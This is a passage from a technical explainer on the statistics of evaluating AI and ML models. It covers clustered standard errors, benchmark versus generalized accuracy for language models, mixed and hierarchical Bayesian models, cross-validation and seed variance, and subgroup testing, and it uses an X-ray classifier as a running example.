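| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The size of the correction is hard to predict. RACE-H has more than three questions per passage, yet accounting for clustering hardly changes its standard error.

Clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, but they need many clusters rather than just many items. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered tests, intervals based on these errors also contained the true value too rarely. Only a Bayesian method that gave each cluster its own accuracy had the right coverage at every test size, although the data were simulated from the same statistical model the method used. Testers who prefer the bootstrap can resample whole clusters, for instance by drawing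 patients and including all their images. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for computing clustered intervals on language model results.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Testers often put each question to the model several times, and the right interval then depends on what the score should describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report with the number AI 800-3, distinguish two quantities:

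- Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
- Generalized accuracy is its performance across all the questions that are similar to those in the benchmark.

If pᵢ is the probability that the model answers question i correctly, benchmark accuracy is the mean of pᵢ over the n questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is the mean over the whole population those questions came from. The usual estimate of both is the share of correct answers to each question, averaged over the questions, but its uncertainty is different for each.

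It has two components. The within-question variance, w, is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and measures how inconsistently the model answers the same question. The between-question variance, b, is the variance of pᵢ, and measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. For one answer to a randomly chosen question, the total variance is b + w. With K answers to each question, the formulas that Miller and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, give for the two components lead to these standard errors:

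| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Mean of the question scores | √[w / (nK)] |
| Generalized accuracy | Mean of the question scores | √[(b + w/K) / n] |

In a large test, the 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors in both cases. To estimate w, testers take the share r of correct answers to each question, calculate r(1 − r) × K / (K − 1), and average the results. They estimate the standard error for generalized accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n.

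Two hypothetical language models illustrate how much the standard errors can differ. Each answers 100 questions ten times and scores 83%. The first always gets the same 83 questions right and the other 17 wrong, while the second has an 83% chance of getting each question right.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Between-question variance | 0.141 | 0 |
| Within-question variance | 0 | 0.141 |
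| SE of benchmark accuracy | 0 points | 1.2 points |
| SE of generalized accuracy | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

If testers treated the 1,000 answers as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 1.2 points for both models. For the first model, that figure is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy. Real evaluations show the same pattern in a milder form. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) cites a study of repeated coding tests in which the interval calculated from pooled answers was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

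The split also helps testers decide whether to spend their budget on more runs or more questions. More runs would tell them nothing new about the first model, but would be as useful as new questions for the second. Most models are somewhere in between. In one of Miller's examples, where the pᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy by a third. Asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. For coding tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends measuring the between-problem variance with a pilot of two or three runs, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems if further runs would add little. Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

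Researchers disagree somewhat about which quantity to report. Ye considers the fixed set the right target for a published benchmark score or for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang thinks people rarely care about a fixed set of questions, but gives a driving theory test with published questions as an exception. For validation, generalized accuracy is normally the relevant quantity because the model will receive new inputs. The X-ray classifier always gives the same output for the same image, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 94%. The interval of 93% to 95% describes its generalized accuracy. That interval applies only to similar images, so accuracy at a hospital with different scanners or patients may fall outside it.

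### NIST's mixed model and its study of 22 language models

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple form, a GLMM for test results is

log[p / (1 − p)] = ability + question effect

Here p is the probability that a language model answers a question correctly. The left-hand side is the log-odds of p, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. Each language model has its own ability, and the question effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that the method estimates from the data. "Mixed" means that the method combines fixed quantities, the abilities, with random ones, the question effects.

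For example, a language model with an ability of 1.6 has an 83% chance of answering an average question correctly. The chance falls to 40% for a question with an effect of −2 and rises to 97% for one with an effect of +2. Generalized accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the distribution of question effects. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 73%, lower than the 83% for an average question, because hard questions reduce the probability by more than easy ones raise it.

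The GLMM can be more precise than a simple average because every language model's answers help estimate how difficult the questions are and how much their difficulty varies. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses a GLMM to compare versions of Google's Gemini, with random effects for 428 questions and for the nine subtests they belong to.

The NIST researchers ran 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The simple average divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The second method, which NIST calls "regression-free", also uses averages but takes account of repeated trials. The third is the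 GLMM. All three gave similar estimates of accuracy, but the intervals differed:

| Quantity | Simple average | Regression-free | GLMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Much too wide | Valid and narrower | Not shown |
| Generalized accuracy | Valid but widest | Narrower | Narrowest |

Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

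The GLMM also separates the variance within questions from the variance between them. A group of the language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", the models solve word problems about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies", they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the penguin questions. Repeating the questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task. To understand the errors on the penguin task, testers should first look for what the hard questions have in common.

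The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models for very small tests

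For agents, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, so testers may have very few results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that is meant to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It arranges results in levels, such as attempts within tasks, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within domains such as coding and reasoning. With domains only, the statistical model is

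- correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)
- log[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] = dⱼ
- dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

where "~" means "follows the distribution". The mean μ and the spread σ are unknown and have priors of their own. Because all the domains share one distribution, results in one affect the estimates for the others. This is partial pooling: a domain with few results moves a long way towards the overall mean, and one with many hardly moves. As a simplified illustration, suppose that what is known from other groups is worth ten answers, five of them correct. A group with 4 correct answers out of 5 then has an estimate of (4 + 5) / (5 + 10) = 60% instead of 80%. For a group with 80 out of 100, the estimate is 85 / 110 = 77%.

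To find the interval for a quantity, a computer draws thousands of plausible values for all the unknowns at once and takes the narrowest range that contains 95% of the draws for that quantity. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 47% of 1,257 coding questions (interval 44% to 49%) and on 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are too narrow in comparison, but the bars they plot cover only one standard error on each side of the average, while their own intervals cover 95%. Ordinary 95% intervals for these data are about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as theirs. They also regard the pooled average, about 78%, as an overestimate, and prefer an overall figure midway between the two domains. The pooled figure is a micro-average and the midway figure is a macro-average, and either can be right.

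Results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, support the approach more strongly. Four language models attempted the tasks about ten times at each setting, and on most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model would predict more intermediate results. A beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each task from a shared distribution, predicted the data better. The researchers recommend this model for agent evaluations in general.

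### What the extra precision assumes

GLMMs and hierarchical Bayesian models gain precision by assuming things that a plain average does not. Testers can check most of these assumptions, at least in part:

| Assumption | Possible result if it is false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Results are independent once the statistical model has allowed for questions and groups | Intervals are too narrow | Look for remaining correlation between related items, such as images of one patient |
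| Difficulties follow the assumed distribution | Estimates are biased or intervals have the wrong width | Simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones |
| Questions that are hard for one language model are hard for the others | A single ability for each model is misleading | Leave some answers out of the fit and predict them |
| Groups are similar enough to inform each other | Pooling hides an unusual group | Compare each group's pooled estimate with its raw score |
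| The priors are reasonable | In a small test, the priors largely decide the result | Simulate data from the priors before fitting, and refit with different priors |

The third check, reported in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), tested the Rasch model, a close relative of the GLMM in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. The researchers left out 20% of the answers that 172 language models had given on 22 datasets, and the fitted Rasch model predicted which of those answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.83. Giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset raised this to 0.87, so a single ability captured most of the pattern but not all of it. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not show whether the intervals have the right width. Wang also points to two earlier studies in which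 models of this type did not work well for language models.

Bayesian software reports diagnostics that show whether the computation worked. HiBayES users run four separate simulations and check that the R-hat statistic is close to 1.00, which indicates that the simulations agree. They also look for divergences, which are warnings that the sampler did not explore some combinations of values properly. A badly chosen statistical model can still pass all these checks. To choose between statistical models, Luettgau and colleagues use WAIC, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data. They used it in the GAIA comparison.

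Priors and pooling need care in robustness testing, where the aim is often to find a group that differs from the rest. In the Claude example, the prior for σ implies that two domains will usually differ by only a few percentage points, but the observed gap was 37 points. With thousands of answers, the data outweighed the prior. With only 20 answers in each domain and the same two accuracies, the prior would have pulled the estimates to within a few points of each other, almost hiding the weakness in coding. Simulating from the prior before the test would reveal this problem, as would reporting each group's raw counts next to its pooled estimate afterwards.

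## Variation across resampled data and repeated training

A confidence interval for the X-ray classifier's 94% score accounts for chance in the choice of test images, but not for variation in the model itself. If the developers had collected slightly different training images, or started training from different random numbers, they would have a different model, probably with a different score. To measure this variation, they have to train the model many times.

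### Methods of repeated training

In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide their data at random into k equal parts (folds). They train a model on all the folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have tested on every fold once. With 2,000 images and ten folds, they train ten models on 1,800 images each and test each model on the other 200. The mean of the ten scores is the cross-validation estimate.

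Stratified cross-validation gives every fold the same proportion of each class, which matters most for rare classes. If only 20 of the 2,000 images showed a disease, a random fold would have about a 12% chance of containing none of them, in which case its sensitivity would be undefined.

Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every item its own fold, so 2,000 images require 2,000 training runs. In bootstrap retraining, developers sample items with replacement until the new training set is as large as the original, then train a model on it. Each new set contains about 63% of the original items, and developers can test the model on the rest or on a separate test set. Bootstrapping the test items instead leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also keep the data the same and change only the random seed, which usually determines a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training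 examples.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| K-fold | Which fold the model is tested on and does not learn from | The pool of data, the hyperparameters |
| Stratified k-fold | The same | Also the class proportions in each fold |
| Leave-one-out | A single item | Almost the whole training set |
| Bootstrap retraining | Which items are in the training set, and how often | The pool of data, the hyperparameters |
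| New seeds | Initial weights, order of examples | Training data, test data, hyperparameters |

In the first four methods, the seed also varies unless the developers fix it. Whenever the data are split, all images of one patient should be on the same side of the split, since otherwise the model can score well by recognising patients. Any tuning also has to happen inside each split. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) treat the hyperparameter search as part of the training procedure, provided that it uses only the training part of the split.

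### The training procedure and the released model

Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten models, but developers normally release an eleventh, trained on all the data. The ten scores therefore measure how well the training procedure works on data of this kind, and are only indirect evidence about the eleventh model.

Each of the ten models learned from less than the full dataset. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) notes that k-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate for a model trained on n(1 − 1/k) items, not on all n. More data usually help, so the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic for a model trained on all n. Under the paper's assumptions, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

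The second difference remains regardless of the number of folds. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model trained on the data at hand from the average error of models trained on many data sets of the same size. They proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error more accurately than the error of the model at hand. In this setting, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of that model's true error, so a good score produced by a lucky draw of noise does not make the fitted model more likely to be good.

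The proof does not cover neural networks, but Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a weak relation between the two quantities in other settings. A researcher comparing two algorithms needs the average error, but a hospital about to use a particular model needs that model's own error, which a test on fresh images estimates directly. Developers can use repeated training to estimate how much the score is likely to change when they next retrain the model.

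### Why fold scores are correlated

Any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training folds, and each model's test images also help train the other nine. An unusual set of images can therefore shift all ten scores in the same direction, so the scores contain less information than ten independent scores would.

Suppose that each fold score has variance v, and that any two have covariance c, a measure of how far they vary together. The variance of their mean is then

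Var(mean) = v/k + (k − 1)c/k

The usual estimate of the variance of the mean score is s²/k, where s is the standard deviation of the k fold scores. If each score has variance v and any two scores have covariance c, the expected value of this estimate is (v − c)/k. This is c less than the true variance, so the usual standard error is too small when the scores are positively correlated.

Developers cannot estimate c and add it. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the variance of the mean score is unbiased for every distribution of data. A simplified version of the argument uses the squares of fold scores and the products of two different fold scores. If μ is the procedure's true average score, these have expected values of v + μ² and c + μ², respectively. To obtain the variance of the mean, developers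 would have to weight the squares by 1/k and the products by (k − 1)/k. These weights add up to one, which leaves an unknown μ² in the result, and it would cancel only if they added up to zero. If unusual data raise all ten scores together, developers see only ten high scores and cannot tell that the data were unusual.

The same obstacle affects repeated random splits, according to *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016). *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) describes cases in which an unbiased estimator does exist, but for a design that uses every possible subset of a fixed size, which would take far too many training runs for a neural network.

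### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, criticised significance tests that ignore variation from the choice of training set. Their best-known remedy replaces the missing information with an assumption: the correlation ρ between two scores equals the share of the data in the test part. The true variance of the mean is v[1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k], and the expected value of s² is v(1 − ρ). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ), and under the assumption the last term is the number of test items divided by the number of training items:

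corrected SE = s × √(1/k + n_test / n_train)

For ten folds, the correction increases the square root from √(1/10) = 0.316 to √(1/10 + 1/9) = 0.459, which makes the standard error about 1.45 times as large. If the scores from the ten folds have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the standard error rises from 0.54 to 0.78 points, and a 95% interval (2.26 standard errors on each side for ten scores) widens from ±1.2 to ±1.8 points.

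The assumption about ρ is a rule of thumb, and there is evidence that it can be wrong in either direction. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification task with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Uncorrected 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They object that such corrections depend on sample sizes and never measure the covariance that causes the problem. Their alternative, nested cross-validation, leaves out one fold at a time, runs cross-validation on the remaining data, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the left-out fold. Its intervals had roughly the right coverage in many examples where the usual ones failed, but it requires many more training runs.

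Eve and colleagues found that repeated splits can be more informative than the rule implies. When 20% of the data is used for testing, the rule puts the variance at no less than a fifth of a single split's, however many splits are used. On real data (tissue scans and language model fine-tuning), 20 random splits were as precise as one split with a test set up to about 11 times as large. In simulations with 200 splits, the equivalent test set ranged from about 5 times as large for ridge regression to 15 times for a method called random features. The comparison with the rule is loose because their measure covers only the noise from finite test data, not differences in quality between the trained models. Still, developers who can run more than five or ten splits may benefit from doing so.

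### One hundred seeds per model

Cross-validation changes the training data, the test data and often the seed at once. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) isolated the effect of the seed by keeping the data splits, hyperparameters, software and hardware the same within each experiment. They ran 186 experiments, each with 100 training runs that used different seeds. In 28 experiments, two families of neural network (ResNets and vision transformers) classified images. In the other 158, four models (Autoformer, iTransformer, NLinear and TSMixer) forecast time series such as electrical transformer temperatures, road traffic and weather.

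The performance metric was accuracy for images and mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecasting errors, for time series. Coakley and Gundersen define robustness here as low variation between seeds, and measure three aspects of it:

- Spread is the range and the standard deviation of the 100 scores.
- Symmetry is their skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, negative if the longer tail is on the low side and positive if it is on the high side.
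- Tail risk is the number of outliers beyond Tukey's fences, which lie 1.5 interquartile ranges below the lower quartile and above the upper one. Bad runs fall below the lower fence for accuracy and above the upper fence for MAE.

They also considered the mean of the worst 5% of runs, but it depends on the metric's scale, so they could not compare it between the two tasks.

Coakley and Gundersen's main analysis covers 122 distributions. A standard test rejected normality for 71 of them: 59 of the 94 for time series and 12 of the 28 for images. The departure from normality was substantial in 39 cases, 37 of them in time series. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that only time-series models are systematically non-normal, but they tested whether more than half of the distributions failed. If all 28 image distributions had been normal, a test at the 5% level would have rejected one or two, so 12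 rejections suggest real, though mostly mild, departures. Some of these may occur only because accuracy can take few distinct values on a small test set.

A few of their results show how differently the runs can be distributed. The number of steps is how far ahead the model forecasts, and ETTh2 and ETTm1 are sets of transformer temperatures:

| Model and data | Mean | Range | Standard deviation | Skewness | Bad outliers in 100 runs |
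|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 images | 91.19% | 1.18 points | 0.22 points | −0.42 | 3 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 images | 92.05% | 3.19 points | 0.61 points | −0.94 | 5 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 images | 93.56% | 1.03 points | 0.17 points | 0.38 | 0 |
| Autoformer, ETTh2, 720 steps | 0.498 | 0.132 | 0.021 | 2.51 | 7 |
| NLinear, ETTh2, 336 steps | 0.428 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 8.36 | 11 |
| NLinear, ETTm1, 720 steps | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 2.04 | 14 |

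The range of 100 values from a normal distribution is usually about five standard deviations. For NLinear on ETTh2, the range is almost ten, because most runs were nearly identical and a few were much worse.

Time-series models averaged 2.83 bad outliers per 100 runs, and image models trained from random weights averaged 1.0. A normal distribution would produce about 0.35 per 100 at each extreme. Good outliers were more common for the image models, at 0.86 per 100 runs, than for the time-series models, at 0.36. Coakley and Gundersen suggest that image models are more stable because researchers have developed more regularization methods for them, which keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

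But the four time-series models differ a great deal. In the published results, NLinear averages 5.6 bad outliers per 100 runs and Autoformer 3.0, while TSMixer averages 1.4 and iTransformer 1.1, close to the figure for images. NLinear and Autoformer therefore account for most of the gap between the tasks. An outlier count also does not measure how bad the outliers are, because the fences that define them depend on the distribution's spread. NLinear had 14 on ETTm1, but its best and worst runs differed by only about 0.5% of the mean error. Autoformer had seven on ETTh2 at 720 steps, where the difference was 26%.

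Mean performance predicted spread poorly. For time series, models with lower errors tended to have a smaller range (correlation 0.42). For images, the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Among the three ResNets in the table, the middle one by accuracy had by far the widest range. But the true correlations may not differ between the two tasks. With only 28 image distributions, a 95% interval for the image correlation runs from about −0.18 to 0.54, which includes the time-series value. The time-series correlation may also be largely due to Autoformer, which had the highest error on every data set and forecast length and nearly always the widest range.

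Model size had no consistent effect either. The smaller time-series model had the lower standard deviation in 111 of 138 comparisons, but this was largely due to the difference between Autoformer, the largest, and NLinear, the smallest. Longer training reduced variation in some models and increased it in others. The range for ResNet20 fell from 11 points after ten epochs, or passes through the training data, to 1.2 after 200. Autoformer's range tripled between the first epoch and the tenth, and its mean error also rose. For the time-series models, the epoch with the lowest mean error generally had one of the smallest ranges, which is a reason to stop training early.

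Coakley and Gundersen's warning of catastrophic failures in high-stakes uses goes further than their data. Developers who test the model they intend to release will normally notice an unlucky run by its low score and can discard it. Unlucky runs are a greater danger if a system retrains itself regularly without a full test each time, or if the damage is confined to a few kinds of input. Pham and colleagues, whom Coakley and Gundersen cite, found that differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. The developers of the X-ray classifier could therefore retrain it with several seeds and compare the scores on the 100 portable images. If accuracy stayed near 70% every time, an unlucky seed could not explain it.

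### What three to ten seeds can reveal

Most studies use between three and ten seeds. If a share p of training runs are bad outliers, the chance of seeing at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average rates from Coakley and Gundersen give these probabilities:

| Number of seeds | Image models (p = 1.0%) | Time-series models (p = 2.83%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
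| 30 | 26% | 58% |
| 100 | 63% | 94% |

Developers would need about 300 seeds for an image model and 105 for a time-series model to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad run. Even if a bad run occurs in a small sample, they may not recognise it as unusual. With three runs, Tukey's method as usually computed can never flag an outlier, because an extreme value widens the interquartile range, which moves the outlier cutoffs further out.

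A few seeds are much more informative about the average than about outliers. ResNet56 has a standard deviation of 0.61 points on CIFAR-10, so the mean of ten runs has a standard error of 0.19 points. Ten seeds for each model would be more than enough to show that ResNet110, which is 1.5 points better on average, is more accurate. But ten runs of ResNet56 would have about a 60% chance of including none of its bad outliers, which were five of its 100 runs.

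Ten seeds also give a rough estimate of the typical spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed one. With three seeds, the upper limit is more than six times the observed value. These limits are unreliable for a skewed distribution like NLinear's, because a sample that contains none of the rare bad runs makes the spread look far too small.

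A single seed can reverse the ranking of two systems. Coakley and Gundersen describe how Reimers and Gurevych reran two systems that recognise names in text, whose published F1 scores were 90.94% and 91.21%. Over many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better.

### Low variation across folds as evidence of robustness

The draft ISO/IEC standard draws two inferences that need qualification. It suggests that a model "is robust and generalizes well" if its performance varies little across folds, and that high variance indicates sensitivity to how the data were split.

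The variation depends partly on the size of the folds. Even if all ten models had a true accuracy of exactly 94%, their scores on folds of 200 images would have a standard deviation of about √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) = 1.7 points, and the best and worst folds would typically be about five points apart. Developers should therefore compare the observed spread with the spread expected from chance, because only an excess suggests that the training procedure is unstable.

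The draft has a similar problem when it treats wide fluctuations in performance across the folds of leave-one-out cross-validation as a sign that a model is not robust. Each fold tests a single image, so its accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. For a model with 94% accuracy, these scores have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points even if leaving out an image never changes the model. To measure stability, developers would have to compare the different models' predictions on the same images.

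Folds from one source also share its limitations and errors. Suppose the developers cross-validate on 2,000 images with the same mix of scanners as the X-ray test set, and every model has the same weakness on portable images. An average fold then contains ten portable images, of which the model gets seven right, and 190 others, of which it gets 181 right. Its score is 188 out of 200, or 94%, and this is about the same in every fold. Stratifying the folds by scanner type would make the scores slightly more uniform without making any model better on portable images. If the hospital's staff made a consistent error when labelling the images, that error would also be in every fold, and the scores would count a model as correct for repeating it.

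Bootstrap retraining has the same limitation. The spread of its results shows how sensitive training is to the chance selection of examples from a single pool of data. The draft says this spread gives insight into robustness against changes in the data distribution, but every resample comes from the same pool, so an image from a scanner that the hospital does not own can never appear in one.

ISO/IEC describe cross-validation as only a rough estimate of how well performance holds up, and mention comparing algorithms' average performance as one use for it. Developers with data from several hospitals can make it more demanding by leaving out a whole hospital each time instead of a random tenth of the images.

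## Performance in known subgroups

Cross-validation does not reveal that the X-ray classifier does badly on portable images, because random folds all contain about the same share of them. Testers can find such a weakness by scoring the classifier separately on each subgroup, a part of the test data that they define in advance by a recorded attribute such as scanner type. Because subgroups are smaller than the full test set, one may look bad by chance, and this becomes more likely as testers examine more of them.

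### Choosing the subgroups

Testers choose most of the attributes based on the domain of use, such as age and scanner type for the X-ray classifier. They often add sex and ethnic group, but technical attributes can matter more. *A4-MR* (2026), which presents a model for magnetic resonance scans, compares results by sex, age, race, scanner manufacturer and field strength, and reports that manufacturer was the only consistent source of disparity.

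To form subgroups, testers need to choose cutoffs for numerical attributes such as age, and they may have to merge rare categories. If they choose the age bands after seeing the scores, they can move a boundary until a gap appears or disappears. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) argues that design choices influence an evaluation's results, and that documenting those choices helps others interpret it.

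### Testing one group against the rest

The classifier was right on 70 of 100 portable images and 1,810 of 1,900 others. The natural comparison is with the other images, because the full test set also contains the portable ones. For two separate groups, the variances of the two accuracies add up:

SE of the difference = √[0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.953 × 0.047 / 1,900] = 0.046

The gap is therefore 25.3 ± 9.0 points, or roughly 16 to 34. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 portable images, so testing more images from other scanners would hardly narrow the range.

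This formula has the same weakness as the Wald interval when a small group's score is close to 0% or 100%. The test can then indicate a difference that does not exist, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses the Wald test for large groups and a Bayesian test for small ones.

A permutation test works for any metric. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, recommend a version with these steps:

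1. Compute the difference between the two groups and divide it by its estimated standard error.
2. Shuffle the scanner labels, so that a random 100 images count as portable.
3. Compute the same ratio for the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a ratio at least as extreme as the real one.

A random 100 of the 2,000 images would contain six errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The portable images contain 30 errors, so almost no random shuffle would produce a gap as large as the real one.

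Dividing by the standard error, called studentization, matters when one group's results vary more than the other's. Suppose a model measures lesion size, and its errors have the same mean in both groups but a standard deviation of 2 mm in the 100 portable images and 1 mm in the rest. Shuffling spreads the more variable cases over both groups, which makes the difference look more stable than it is. Without studentization, a test at the 5% level would report a difference in the mean about 28% of the time. Simulations in *Randomization Inference* (2024) show the same problem, and studentization returns the error rate to approximately its intended level. The problem does not arise for plain accuracy, because two groups with the same true accuracy also have the same variance.

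### The worst of many groups

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 94% in each of 20 groups, and testers score 100 images from each. The observed accuracies will differ by chance. On average the worst group scores about 89% and the best about 98%, an apparent gap of nearly nine points where none exists. The worst score depends on how many groups there are and how large they are:

| Groups | Images in each | Average score of the worst group |
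|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 91.1% |
| 20 | 100 | 89.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 87.3% |
| 20 | 25 | 83.9% |

Picking the group with the lowest score creates a selection effect, because that group's score tends to be low partly by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst and the largest deviation from the mean, are all biased upward. An attribute with 40 categories can therefore appear to have larger differences between groups than one with 15, even if the true differences are the same.

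For the variance between groups, they give the size of the bias exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example with 20 groups of 100 images, the true variance between groups is zero and each group's score has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes this bias.

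An ordinary bootstrap overstates how much performance varies between groups, because each resample adds new sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with the same true accuracy of 80%. In 1,000 repetitions, the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. Their "double-corrected" method subtracts both sources of noise, and its interval contained zero 99.7% of the time. They also tested an income classifier on US census records. Its true positive rate appeared to differ by race and by age when they used the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero.

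Testers who want to report the worst group's score can estimate how much of its shortfall is due to choosing the group for its low score. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) does this for clinical trials where researchers select a subgroup with a large treatment effect. The method repeats the selection on many perturbed versions of the data, measures how much the selected subgroup's effect is overestimated each time, and subtracts the average overestimate from the original estimate. If testers can collect new data, a simpler solution is to test the model on new images from the worst group.

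### Multiple tests and minimum group sizes

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no true differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. Holm's version detects at least as many differences. Testers sort the p-values, compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even if the tests are related. The p-value for the portable images would be well below the threshold under either method.

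Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to find. Among 20 groups of 100 images, a group would need an observed accuracy of about 85% or less to count as significantly different from the others at 94%. If its true accuracy were 85%, testers would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues dealt with this by reporting uncorrected p-values for their 20 main comparisons between the two X-ray tools, and adding Bonferroni and Holm corrections to check which findings held up.

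Another remedy is a minimum group size, which reduces the number of tests and excludes the noisiest scores. But combining several attributes quickly produces small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnic group, eight have fewer than ten patients. A minimum of 25 patients would exclude nearly half of the combinations, and a model could fail in any of them without anyone noticing.

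### Pooling results across groups

Testers can keep small groups in the analysis with partial pooling, as in the hierarchical models for very small tests. In a simple empirical Bayes version, the estimate is a weighted average of the overall mean and the group's own score, which has a weight of

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² is the estimated true variance between groups, σ² the variance of a single result and n the group's size. Suppose the 1,900 other X-ray images form 19 groups of 100, each with an accuracy of about 95.3%. The portable group's weight is then 0.83, and its estimate moves from 70% to 74%. When all 20 groups have the same true accuracy, τ² is usually estimated at close to zero, so an unlucky group at 89% moves most of the way back to 94%.

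Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression also takes account of which attributes the groups share. It describes each group a by a list of features φ(a), and models its true score as

μ(a) = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

There is one feature for each attribute value, such as "female" or "Hispanic", and one for each complete combination. Others describe the group's cases, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. To find the coefficients θ, a computer minimises

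Σ [μ(a) − observed score of a]² / σ²(a) + λ × Σ |θⱼ|

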